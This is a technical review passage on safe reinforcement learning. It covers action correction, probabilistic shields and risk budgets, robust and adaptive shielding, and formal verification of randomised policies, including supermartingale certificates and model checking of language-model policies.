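One experiment shows that the details of training can matter. Ma and colleagues kept the correction but made the learning update treat the scaling factor as a constant. In a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits, success fell from 98% to 3%, although every step stayed valid. In a cup-placing task with position limits only, it fell from 97% to 95%. The large drop may be a form of the windup that affects clipped Gaussians. If a limit shortens a move, an update that ignores the scaling can keep lengthening the proposed move, which the program then shortens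 even more.

ActSafeGuard does not completely remove the zero-gradient problem. Once a move reaches a limit, making it longer has no effect, so the gradient with respect to its length is zero. Only changes of direction that shift the end point along the limit still give a nonzero gradient, and no such changes are possible with a single joint.

The method needs only the distance to the nearest limit, so it can also handle some non-convex sets. On a physical robot, Ma and colleagues used an L-shaped corridor to keep the gripper over a track while it guided a ball with a magnet. ActSafeGuard stayed in the corridor and succeeded in all five trials, while the uncorrected policy left the corridor and succeeded in four.

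## Shields that limit the probability of harm

A correction can keep every action safe only if the designers know the worst outcome the environment could produce. Often every useful action carries some risk, and the designers can only limit how much. Many designers use a constrained Markov decision process, which gives each action a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected cost. The policy can still take unsafe actions within that limit. A shield can restrict individual actions by using a model of the environment to block or change risky choices.

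### Expected cost

Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, another earns 0 at a cost of 0, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.1. The best policy takes the costly action 10% of the time, which meets the constraint exactly. That action stays in the policy's support, and the chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%.

A limit on the expected total cost of a run is stricter. If the limit is 0.1 and each harmful action costs 1, the probability that a run includes a harmful action is at most 10%, but the action is still available in every run. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes constrained MDPs as often inappropriate where safety is critical, because they enforce safety only in expectation.

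A classical shield instead removes unsafe actions from the support and rescales the other probabilities, as a mask does. It analyses everything that could follow an action, and counts the action as safe if it does not raise the lowest achievable probability of harm. If the system starts in a state where harm is completely avoidable, the shield guarantees that it never reaches a bad state, though only within the model used for the analysis.

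The weakness of a classical shield is that it blocks any action that adds even a tiny risk. In one test, Heck and colleagues used a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, and the shield allowed only 2% of the actions a reward-seeking agent proposed.

### Thresholds for single actions

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history and the distribution the policy proposes, and returns the distribution from which the system samples. The history includes the earlier distributions as well as the states and actions. This definition covers classical shields and delta-shields, an earlier attempt to allow some risk.

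A delta-shield compares the risk of the proposed choice, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, with the lowest risk achievable from the current state. The shield allows the choice if δ times the first risk is no more than the second, where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it restricts the choice to safe actions.

In an example adapted from the paper, a robot twice has to choose between a shortcut, which causes harm 10% of the time, and a harmless detour. It then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of harm. The total risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. If the limit is 20%, the robot may take one shortcut but not both.

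At each choice, the shortcut has a risk of 19% and the lowest achievable risk is 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts, and the total risk exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.6, it blocks both, although one would be acceptable. No value of δ works, because whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the robot took the first, and a delta-shield does not take earlier choices into account. Heck and colleagues also prove that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where a single choice that the shield allows exceeds the limit.

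### A run with risk thresholds

Practical tools still use thresholds for single actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents one such tool, TempestPy, along with a set of small grid worlds. TempestPy translates a grid world into a formal model and calculates the risk of every action in every state, again assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It then masks the actions whose risk is above the threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

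In one task, an agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava, and slippery tiles push it north or south 10% of the time. Pranger and Könighofer trained PPO agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield, five times per setting. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

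The thresholds work by keeping the agent at a distance from the lava. In a simplified cliff covered entirely in slippery tiles, every move has a 10% chance of sliding the agent one row towards the lava instead of where it meant to go. An agent that always tries to move away has a 1/9 chance of ever sliding one row closer than its starting row, so its risk from row k is (1/9)^k. The other risks can be calculated from this.

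| Rows from the lava | Lowest achievable risk | Risk of a step sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 0.027% |

With a threshold of 0.01, the agent may walk parallel to the lava in the third row, but with a threshold of 0.001 it may do so only from the fourth row. If it slides into the second row, even moving away from the lava exceeds both thresholds, so the fallback rule applies.

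Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, which is true of each action the shield allows under the threshold but not of a whole run. Twenty sideways steps in the third row, with a retreat after every slide, have a total risk of about 2.3%, although each step is well below the 1% threshold. Small probabilities accumulate over a run, as they do for a softmax policy's stray actions.

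A threshold of zero does not have this problem, since a sum of zeros is still zero. Pranger and Könighofer used one in their second task, where the agent has to avoid a patrolling adversary. They designed the shield for an adversary that always makes the worst possible move. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent was still running into it at the end of training.

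Goodall and Belardinelli keep the total probability of harm within the limit by dividing that limit among the steps. If a run has 100 steps and the limit is 1%, each action gets a threshold of 0.01%. When the agent proposes a riskier action, a backup policy trained for safety acts instead. Any harm can then be traced to the last proposed action that the shield allowed, and that action adds at most its threshold to the total. This method makes the agent cautious. On the simplified cliff, it could walk parallel to the lava only from the fifth row.

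### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues call these properties strong safety and strong permissiveness, and prove that for any limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield has both. When the limit is zero, a classical shield has both.

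Their proof needs only a five-state example, which one can picture as a building with two corridors. A fair coin sends a robot into the left or the right corridor. Each corridor has a safe door and a harmful door, and the limit is 50%. Three policies matter:

- Harmful door on the left, safe door on the right. The risk is 50%, so this policy is safe.
- Safe door on the left, harmful door on the right. This policy is also safe.
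- Harmful door in both corridors. The risk is 100%.

Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and proposes the harmful door. The proposal could come from the first policy or the third, with the same history in either case. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If it allows the door, it must block the harmful door on the right to stop the third policy, and then it interferes with the second.

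The probability of harm depends on everything the policy might do, but a shield monitors only the path the system is on. This is not a problem when the limit is zero, because no path may lead to harm and the shield can check each path separately. Checking a fixed policy as a whole also avoids the problem, because the check can cover both corridors.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore needs an assumption about the paths it can't observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on them. At each step it calculates how much the proposed choice raises the risk above the lowest achievable level, multiplies this by the probability of having reached that point, and adds the result to a running total. It allows the choice as long as the total stays within a budget, which is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at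 the start.

For the robot with two shortcuts, this budget is 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. If the robot proposes to toss a coin between the first shortcut and the detour, its risk is 14.5%. This uses 4.5 points, so the shield allows it. If the robot instead takes the first shortcut for certain, it uses 9 points. Taking the second for certain as well would use 8.1 more and exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it.

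The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the first choice and always takes the shortcut at the second. The total is 8.55 points on the path with two shortcuts and 9 points on the path with one, so neither exceeds the budget, but the risk over both paths is 23%. In the corridor example, opening the harmful door uses exactly 50 points in either corridor, so the shield allows both doors and the risk is 100%.

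The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the policy does the most harmful thing on every path the shield can't observe. The agent must therefore bring the risk down from the worst policy's level before it may take risky actions. In the shortcut example, the worst policy has a risk of 27.1%, and the robot must first reduce this by 7.1 percentage points. The coin toss would reduce it by only 4.05 points, so the shield replaces it with the detour, which reduces it by 8.1. The robot may then take the second shortcut, for a total risk of 19%.

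This shield makes every policy safe, but it can be very strict. It blocks the harmful door in both corridors, although a 50% limit would allow that door in one of them. Heck and colleagues found in experiments that pessimistic shields were about as restrictive as classical ones and that optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

### Saturated shields

A shield is saturated if it is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. One saturated shield for the corridors always allows the harmful door on the left and never allows the one on the right. Another allows each harmful door with a probability of up to 50%. Neither is better in general, so somebody has to decide where the system may take risks. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit.

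The two corridor shields also show how weak a probabilistic guarantee is for a single action. The first lets a robot in the left corridor open a door that is certain to cause harm, and meets the limit only because half of all runs take the right corridor. The second lets the robot open the same door with a probability of 50% but not 60%. Such a shield determines which probabilities of taking an action are valid in a state, rather than which actions are valid.

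Heck and colleagues can approach a saturated shield, but they have no algorithm that produces one outright. They start from the classical shield and go through a log of the choices an agent proposed, adding each choice to the allowed list if the worst policy that the expanded list permits still meets the limit. The order matters, because allowing the harmful door on the left leaves too little of the permitted risk to allow the one on the right.

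The program can also build the shield while the agent runs, but it must wait until the end of each episode to update it. If it updated at every step, then in an episode where the robot went left, it would change the shield to allow the harmful door on the left and let the robot through. In an episode where the robot went right, it would start from the same original shield and do the same with the harmful door on the right. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the robot would come to harm in every episode.

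### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a 15-cell corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks. They tested three agents on each, one that sought only reward, one trained to be cautious and one that acted at random. The table shows results for the reward-seeking agent with a limit of 20%. In each pair, the first number is the probability of harm over 50 steps and the second is the share of proposed choices that the shield allowed. The additive delta-shield limits how many percentage points a choice may add to the risk.

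| Task | No shield | Classical | Additive delta | Built online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 74% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 6.2%, 87% | 15.5%, 92% |
| Drone, small | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 5.4%, 24% |
| Drone, large | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 0%, 16% |

On the large drone task, the additive delta-shield was more permissive than the online shield and still led to less harm. But nothing guarantees such a result. With the additive shield, the probability of harm exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. The worst case was the power-management task, where the limit was 1% and the probability of harm was 47.9%.

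The memoryless shields in the last column are built the same way but do not use the history. They allowed more than the online shield on the power-management task but far less on the drone tasks, so memory usually helps.

The constructed shields need a lot of data, since they allow only choices that appear in that data. For the random agent on the small drone task, a shield built from a million logged steps allowed 72% of choices, no more than the classical shield did. Speed was less of a problem, as even the online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second. All the guarantees assume that the designers know every transition probability that matters for safety.

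### Risk budgets

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces ProSh, a method that gives the agent a budget and adds it to the state. The budget is the expected cost that the agent may still incur. For each action, the agent proposes a probability and a share of the budget.

The shield first raises any share that is too small to cover the lowest expected cost that could follow the action. It then averages the shares, weighted by the actions' probabilities. If the average exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost. Without discounting, the backup action gets the probability

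λ = (t − x) / (t − q)

where t is the average share, x is the remaining budget and q is the expected cost of the backup action. The agent's own proposal gets the rest.

This example uses the two actions from the start of this section, but with a budget of 0.1 for the whole run. If the agent proposes the costly action with certainty, t is 1 and q is 0, so λ is 0.9. The system takes the costly action 10% of the time, and the budget is then zero whichever action it took. A classical shield would block the costly action completely. So would a method that subtracts the actual cost from the budget after each step, because taking the costly action once costs more than 0.1.

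ProSh has no model of the environment. A critic learns the lowest expected costs from experience, and the guarantee depends on how accurate it is. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is γ, the expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget, which must itself cover the lowest estimated cost. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the second term is 2, which is a fifth of the limit of 10 that the researchers used in several of their tests. Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried. The bound therefore holds throughout training, but says little while the critic is still poor.

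This is also a guarantee about discounted cost, which isn't the same as the probability of harm. If γ is 0.99, harm at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as harm at the first step. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by training their backup policy on a cost that counts harm equally whenever it happens.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. On two tasks with a speed limit, its cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training. On two where the robot had to circle within boundaries, its cost stayed below the limit after a few steps. On the two with hazards to avoid, its average cost was below the limit, but not by a safe margin, and the only clearly safe method earned almost no reward.

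ProSh can match the best safe policy only in deterministic environments. In the corridor example, a robot with a budget of 0.5 before the coin toss enters either corridor with 0.5 left, so it can open the harmful door at most half the time. If only the harmful door on the left earned a reward, the robot would do better with a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The researchers suggest that a future version could learn how to divide the budget among the possible next states.

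### When the probabilities are estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), lets the agent divide the risk budget itself. Before each step, the agent proposes a budget for each possible next state. The shield allows the proposal if the average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget and each one is at least the lowest achievable risk in its state.

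The researchers prove that every policy this shield allows is safe. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the shield allows for every safe policy one that earns almost as much. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent provides information that the shields in the theorem never receive. To choose the harmful door on the left, a robot has to request a budget of 1 for the left corridor and 0 for the right before the coin toss. A policy of choosing both harmful doors would need an average budget of 1, which the shield refuses.

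The shield also works when the designers know only a range for each probability, because it uses the worst case within the range. Suppose the chance of going left is between 40% and 60%. A budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right could average 0.6, which is over the limit of 0.5. The robot has to reduce the left-hand budget to 0.83, so it can open the harmful door there at most 83% of the time.

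The ranges come from samples. If an action has caused no harm in 1,000 trials, a simple estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.37%. Designers need wider intervals to be 95% confident about all the probabilities in a model at once. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, the upper end rises to 1.1%. Designers can never prove from data alone that a transition is impossible, so they must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for each one that can.

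The final guarantee contains two probabilities. The first is the permitted chance of harm in each run. The second is the 5% chance that the data were misleading and the shield is wrong. More runs do not reduce this second probability, because a wrong shield stays wrong in every run.

The researchers compared their shield with one that treats the simple estimates as exact. They used two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The shield based on simple estimates often violated the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met the requirement wherever the researchers could build it, but earned less reward with few samples. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The proof is better evidence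 of safety than the test scores, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that causes harm in 10% of episodes would still have a 21% chance of causing none in 15 episodes.

For agents that learn from a fixed dataset, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a chosen level of confidence, a shield built from such intervals allows only actions whose true risk is below a threshold. The threshold again applies to single actions, so the result does not establish the total risk of a run.

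### Learning the model while acting

Robust shielding needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state before training starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the designers know which transitions are possible. The agent collects data as it learns, and the program recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

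Suppose the data show that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes the highest risk consistent with the data and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes the lowest and allows it. Under the robust shield, the agent never collects the data that might show the risk to be 10%. Brorholt and colleagues found that a cautious shield could stop the agent from exploring large parts of the environment, even where every action was safe.

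Their solution is to let the agent bypass the shield on 5% of steps, when it explores by picking at random from all the actions, including those the shield would block. The method therefore can't guarantee safety during training, and the researchers don't claim it does. In two of their five test environments, agents that explored only within the shield missed better routes.

After training, the shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, a fallback rule allows those whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The shield doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, so the risk over a whole episode can exceed 5%. In an aircraft task where episodes last only 20 steps, the shield mostly relied on the fallback rule, and 8.3% of the final policies' episodes were unsafe.

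The number of steps the shield looks ahead matters a great deal. The table shows two of the environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping. In Gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Each figure is an average over 100 training runs.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes |
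|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no better than no shield, because the agent still took the risky road. In Gravity, each extension reduced both the harm and the reward.

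A shield that looks more than one step ahead normally needs a model of the environment. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, instead train a critic to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions, called an option, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked one step at a time, and the agents performed the task equally well. The critic removes the need for a complete model, but the shield's long-range protection then depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

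## Verifying a trained randomised policy

A shield changes a policy's choices while the agent runs. Designers can instead leave a trained policy as it is and calculate how likely it is to cause harm. A Markov decision process has no single probability of failure, because that depends on which actions the agent takes. A fixed policy supplies the missing probabilities and turns the process into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known chances. In this induced Markov chain, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

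P(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s′|s, a)

Suppose a policy takes a risky action 2% of the time, the action fails 10% of the time, and everything else is harmless. Each step then has a 0.2% chance of failure, and the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. For a chain with many states, a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the risk by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in bad states and 0 in all others. For each additional step, the risk in a state that isn't bad is the average risk of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities.

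This calculation depends on the 2% probability, which a neural network may change from state to state. If the state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed, no program can check every value, but a program may still be able to prove that the probability always lies between 1% and 3%. The risk over 50 steps would then lie between about 4.9% and 13.9%, which is enough to approve the policy under a 15% limit but not under a 10% limit.

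### Intervals for groups of states

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) use such intervals to verify softmax policies with continuous states and a short list of actions. Their program divides the states into groups, called abstract states. One group might contain every state in which a car is 3 to 4 metres behind another and drives at 28 to 29 metres per second. For each group and action, the program calculates a region that contains every state the action could lead to.

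The method also needs bounds on the policy's probabilities within each group. An optimisation program finds the lowest and highest score the network can give each action in the group. It can't bound the probabilities directly because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, isn't linear. But an action's probability rises with its own score and falls with the others, so its highest score and the others' lowest scores give an upper bound, and the opposite extremes give a lower bound. (The paper's formula for the upper bound uses 1 minus the others' lowest scores, which doesn't always give an upper bound and is probably a misprint.) For example, if the risky action scores between 0 and 0.5 and the only safe one between 4 and 4.6, the risky action's probability is between 1.0% and 2.9%.

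The result is an interval Markov decision process, whose transitions each have a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The program finds the highest failure probability that these ranges allow. Bacci and Parker prove that the real policy's failure probability over the same number of steps is never higher. They don't guarantee a lower bound, so a high upper bound doesn't show that a policy is dangerous.

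If the range for any action in a group is wider than a chosen limit, the program splits the group. It samples 1,000 states to see where the policy's probabilities change, and cuts there. Splitting tightens the bound but creates more groups to analyse. To save time, the program can merge a new group into an earlier one that contains it, though this loosens the bound.

The table shows some of the results. The ball must keep bouncing, the car must not pass the one in front, and the pendulum must stay close enough to upright to recover.

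| Task | Steps | Shape of groups | Widest range allowed | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 63% | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0% | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 5.7% | 69 |

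The bound depends heavily on how the program groups the states. For cruise control, changing the grouping lowers the bound from 62% to 3.1% but takes two more hours.

A 0% chance of the ball stopping within 20 steps is odd for a softmax policy, which gives every action a positive probability in every state. Either no sequence of actions can stop the ball in that time, in which case we learn little about this particular policy, or the chance is small and was rounded to zero.

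These were small problems. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the horizons were typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. They also assumed a deterministic environment, so the policy was the only source of randomness.

### Building the chain state by state

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build a Markov chain from the network's action probabilities, without analysing the network itself. Their program starts in the initial state and runs the network to get the probability of each action. It adds every action with a probability above zero, along with the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. In their example, the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads from A to B with probability 0.2, so the chain goes from A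 to B with probability 0.06. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact risk.

Because the program only queries the network, the method works for networks of any size. One of the test policies had two layers of 1,024 neurons. The method requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy without memory. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies the same construction to randomised policies from quantum reinforcement learning.

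An earlier version of the method followed only the most likely action in each state. On Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a wall while objects fall, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, but the correct probability for the policy that samples its actions was 1. The two methods agreed on the questions asked about two other games, so agreement on one task doesn't show that the shortcut is safe on another.

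The collision probability of 1 is for a run with no time limit, so even a small risk at every step could produce it. To find out how soon a collision is likely, a designer has to calculate the probability of one within a fixed number of steps.

Gross and Spieker's program is supposed to save work by building only the states the policy can reach. In all of their tests, however, it built as many states as the full decision process has, probably because a softmax excludes no actions. On Crazy Climber, building and checking the chain took 1,313 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the full process without the policy. Masks would reduce the number of states if they made some states unreachable, but the program would have to query the policy with the mask applied.

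### One decision or a whole run

Crazy Climber also illustrates a distinction that *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes. Step-wise verification examines single decisions, while multi-step verification examines what happens as the policy and the environment interact. In the survey's step-wise example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier has to prove that "forward" never gets the highest score, even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong.

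That proof is enough for a robot that always takes the highest-scoring action. A robot that samples its actions might turn left with probability 40%, turn right with probability 30% and drive forward into the obstacle with probability 30%. For a randomised policy, the verifier has to bound the probability of "forward" instead of its rank, and work out how the risk accumulates. Bacci and Parker do this, as do Gross and Spieker.

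According to Marzari and colleagues, step-wise tools are the most mature, while multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so the run times of different multi-step methods are hard to compare. The main obstacle is the number of states, which grows quickly when a verifier has to follow whole runs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) adds that dividing a real environment faithfully into discrete states is usually unrealistic.

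### Certificates for continuous systems

With continuous noise, such as wind, a single action can lead to infinitely many next states. A certificate makes it unnecessary to follow them all. It is a function V that gives every state a number, chosen so that the number falls on average at each step. The sequence of these numbers is therefore a supermartingale, meaning a sequence that never rises on average.

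*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses a supermartingale, V, to prove that a system settles in a target region. V is never negative and falls by at least ε on average at every step outside the region. If V starts at 10 and ε is 0.1, the system takes at most 100 steps on average to reach the region, so it gets there with probability 1.

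Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, want to prove that a system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state, with a probability of at least ρ. A standard certificate for this, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, meets three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
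- Outside the goal, V falls by at least some fixed amount on average at each step, as long as it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 99%, V has to rise from 1 to 100 before anything goes wrong. This is like a gambler who starts with £1, plays games that lose money on average, and has to reach £100. The chance of ever getting there is at most 1%, because a higher chance would leave the gambler with more than £1 on average.

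In Badings and colleagues' method, V is a neural network. A verifier checks the conditions on a grid of states and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a function can change, to cover the states in between. Proving a probability of 99.9999% requires V to reach a million in the unsafe states, which makes V very steep, so the grid has to be very fine. They therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their calculations, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants.

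On four tasks with two state variables, the method proved 99.9999% in under three minutes on average. Without the two improvements, it took 12 minutes to prove 80% for a pendulum and could not reliably prove 90%. In preliminary tests with four state variables, the full method proved 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts. According to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), such methods are limited to low dimensions because they divide the state space, and sometimes the noise, into cells.

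However, Badings and colleagues' program also changes the policy when it can't find a certificate. They acknowledge that it therefore solves a different problem, finding a policy with a proof. The final policy does have a valid proof, but the success rates don't show how often the program could verify a policy it couldn't change. With an unchanged policy, a failed search would also prove nothing, since the program might have missed a certificate.

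Certificates may also come from value functions, which reinforcement learning often estimates anyway. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that if a policy meets its specification with probability 1, its value function under a suitable reward contains a certificate. Their experiments covered only finite decision processes, and a learned estimate would still need checking because a small error could break one of the certificate's conditions.

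### What certificates assume about the policy

Lechner et al. and Badings et al. both assume a bounded state space and a deterministic policy whose action changes gradually with the state. All the randomness comes from the environment's noise, which Badings et al. also require to be bounded.

A randomised policy can sometimes meet these assumptions if the verifier treats the policy's own random numbers as noise. The one-number formula for a truncated Gaussian is suitable because it turns a number between 0 and 1 into an action that changes smoothly with the mean and standard deviation. A softmax policy is harder to verify this way because, for a given random number, a tiny change in the state can switch the action from "left" to "right". The argument that covers the states between grid points then no longer works.

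### Noise without a limit

A plain Gaussian does not meet the requirement for bounded noise because its tails are unbounded. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system with unbounded disturbances will leave any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever, because eventually one disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step.

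Suppose a robot walks along a path two metres wide. It returns to the middle before each step, and Gaussian noise in its action then moves it sideways with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. It leaves the path only if the noise moves it more than five standard deviations, which happens about once in 1.7 million steps. The probability that it leaves the path at least once is 0.003% over 50 steps and 99.7% over ten million. Because this probability is never zero, no verification method can prove that the robot is absolutely safe.

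A worst-case analysis fails even for a single step because it must include every draw the Gaussian could produce. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) notes that it would judge any bounded set unsafe. Most work on safe control avoids the problem by assuming disturbances with known bounds, but *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes such disturbances as uncommon in practice. Even with known bounds, a worst-case analysis may not be useful, since *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) warns that it can be overly conservative.

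Clipping or truncating the action restores a bound on the noise from the policy. An absolute proof may then be possible, but it has to cover every sequence of actions in the policy's support. A Gaussian truncated or clipped to [−1, 1] can produce any action in that range at every step, so the proof would also have to hold for every other policy whose actions stay in that range. Training can make harmful actions rare, but an absolute proof has to cover them however rare they are.

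The alternative is to limit the time. Cosner and colleagues use a function h that measures the safety margin. It is at least 0 in safe states and never more than some maximum M. In the simplest version of their result, the controller keeps at least a fraction α of the margin on average at each step. The probability of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

1 − (h₀/M) · α^K

where h₀ is the margin at the start. If the system starts at the maximum and α is 0.999, the limit is 4.9% over 50 steps and 63% over a thousand. This result allows unbounded noise, though its limit approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

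### Proofs and estimates

Marzari and colleagues also distinguish formal from probabilistic verification. The terms can be confusing because a formal proof can be about a probability. For example, Bacci and Parker's 3.1% is an upper limit on the chance of failure that is certain to hold if their model is right. Probabilistic methods in the survey's sense often work from samples and, like the robust shield, have a small chance of being wrong.

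*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) gives a guarantee with both kinds of probability. The method needs enough samples of the noise, but not its distribution. With confidence 1 − δ, a system that starts in the certified set stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 95.1% for 50 steps. The method requires the system to withstand every sampled disturbance, however rare, so the certified set can be very small or even empty.

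*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) uses sampling to verify policies with memory, which Gross and Spieker's method excludes. These policies are recurrent networks, which store information about the past in a hidden state. Existing tools often give overly cautious or inconclusive answers because they only coarsely approximate the possible hidden states. The new method samples hidden states by running the policy, estimates how often the policy misbehaves, and bounds the error of that estimate.

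Samples can also provide the ranges of transition probabilities for an interval Markov decision process. A range that starts at zero leaves open whether the transition can happen. If the chance of failure per step is between 0 and 0.1%, the chance of ever failing could be 0 or 1. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, enough samples can establish which transitions are possible, with high probability. Its other procedure, which uses Lipschitz constants, may include transitions that never appeared in the data.

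### Language models

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the state-by-state method to language models that choose actions in small tasks such as driving a taxi. The paper's program describes each state in a prompt and converts the model's reply into an action. If the reply isn't a valid action, the program uses a default action or stops with an error.

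The software that ran the models did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers fixed the random seed and verified a deterministic policy. Their result covers only the reply that this seed produces for each prompt. A different seed could produce different replies and a different risk.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) includes sampling in the verification. Following every token would create far too large a Markov chain, so the program follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5%, drops paths that become very unlikely, and records how much probability it has discarded. The true probability of a valid output is at least the total probability of the valid outputs the program found, and at most that total plus the probability of the paths it discarded or cut off at the length limit.

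The test used a small model that plans how to manufacture parts. A version trained on 15% of the data got every answer in the test set right when it always chose the most likely token. When the model sampled tokens instead, the program could confirm a complete, correctly formed plan for only 90.7% of the probability on average. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the figure was 97.4%.

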